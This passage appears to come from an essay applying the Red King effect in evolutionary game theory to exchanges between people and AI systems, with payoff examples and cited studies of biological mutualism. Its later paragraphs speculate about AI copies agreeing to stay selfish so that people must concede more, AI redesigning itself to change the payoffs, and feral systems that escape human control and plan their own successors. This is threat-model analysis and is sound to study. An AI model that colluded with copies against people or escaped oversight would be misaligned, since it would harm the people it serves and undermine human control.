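Suppose 20% of each species is generous at the start, and one species evolves ten times as fast as the other. Generosity spreads in both, since partners who give something are scarce. By the time two-thirds of the fast species is generous, the share in the slow species has risen only to about 22%. From then on, selfish members do better in the slow species, while generous members still do better in the fast one. Eventually everyone in the fast species is generous and gets 2, and everyone in the slow species is selfish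 and gets 4. The slow species ends up with more because the fast species adapts to it before the slow one has changed much.

Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, reached a similar result, in which the fast-adapting species becomes highly cooperative and the slow one gives little in return. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* applies the idea to corals. The algae inside a coral evolve faster than the coral does, and the model predicts that the coral will keep pushing the more exploitative algae back towards generosity. The model leaves out differences between places, such as light levels, and may need changes because each coral houses many algae. It also needs testing against data from both partners.

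The Red King effect would favor people, the slow side beside AI, only from some starting points. If 90% of each species is generous, selfish individuals do better in both, and the fast species becomes selfish first. When its generous share has fallen to two-thirds, 89% of the slow species is still generous. The fast species ends up with a payoff of 4 and the slow one with 2. People would be in the slow species' position here if they began by giving AI systems generous access to money, energy and computers. They would get the larger payoff if they began by bargaining hard.

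The number of participants matters too. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) found that faster evolution may be the better strategy when several individuals interact at once, even where slower evolution wins between two. This is possibly because other partners can make up for a selfish one. If two selfish partners in the example each got 1.5 instead of 0, generosity would be the better choice only while fewer than a third of the other species was generous. The slow side would then win from far fewer starting points. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) likewise found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can shift the advantage from one side to the other. Since billions of people might deal with far more AI copies, the two-partner result is a poor basis for a forecast.

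### When one side can redesign itself

In the Red King model, behaviour evolves but the payoffs stay the same. An AI lineage that could redesign itself might change the payoffs, for instance by learning to repair its own machines. In the example, suppose this gives an AI system 3 instead of 0 when both sides are selfish. Selfishness is then better for it whatever people do. People still get nothing if both sides are selfish, so they do better to be generous, and the AI systems end up with 4 while people get 2. The same would happen if the AI system got any payoff above 2 when both sides are selfish. Changing slowly would no longer help people.

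Foresight could also remove the advantage people get from changing slowly. In the case that begins with 20% generosity, AI systems become generous because each one gains immediately by doing so. At the start, a generous system gets 2.2 on average and a selfish one gets 0.8. But if all the AI systems agreed to remain selfish, people would have to become more generous to keep the exchange going, and the systems would eventually get 4 each. Copies that shared the same aims might be able to keep such an agreement. People could also try to hold out, and the side able to go without the exchange for longer would be in the stronger position.

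People can use the same advantage deliberately. A constitutional rule that reserves certain land or power stations for human use, and is very hard to repeal, makes people slow to give way. AI systems that still needed people would have to adapt to the rule. This slowness would help people get better terms of trade, but it would be dangerous in security, where they would need to change their defences as fast as feral systems found ways round them.

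Boudry and Friederich suggest that AI systems that escaped human control might not evolve blindly, because capable systems could plan their own successors. They conclude that selfishness produced by blind selection would not be the main worry in that case. Planned change would remove one reason to expect selfish AI, but the systems would then choose which traits to keep for their own purposes, and people would no longer have that choice.
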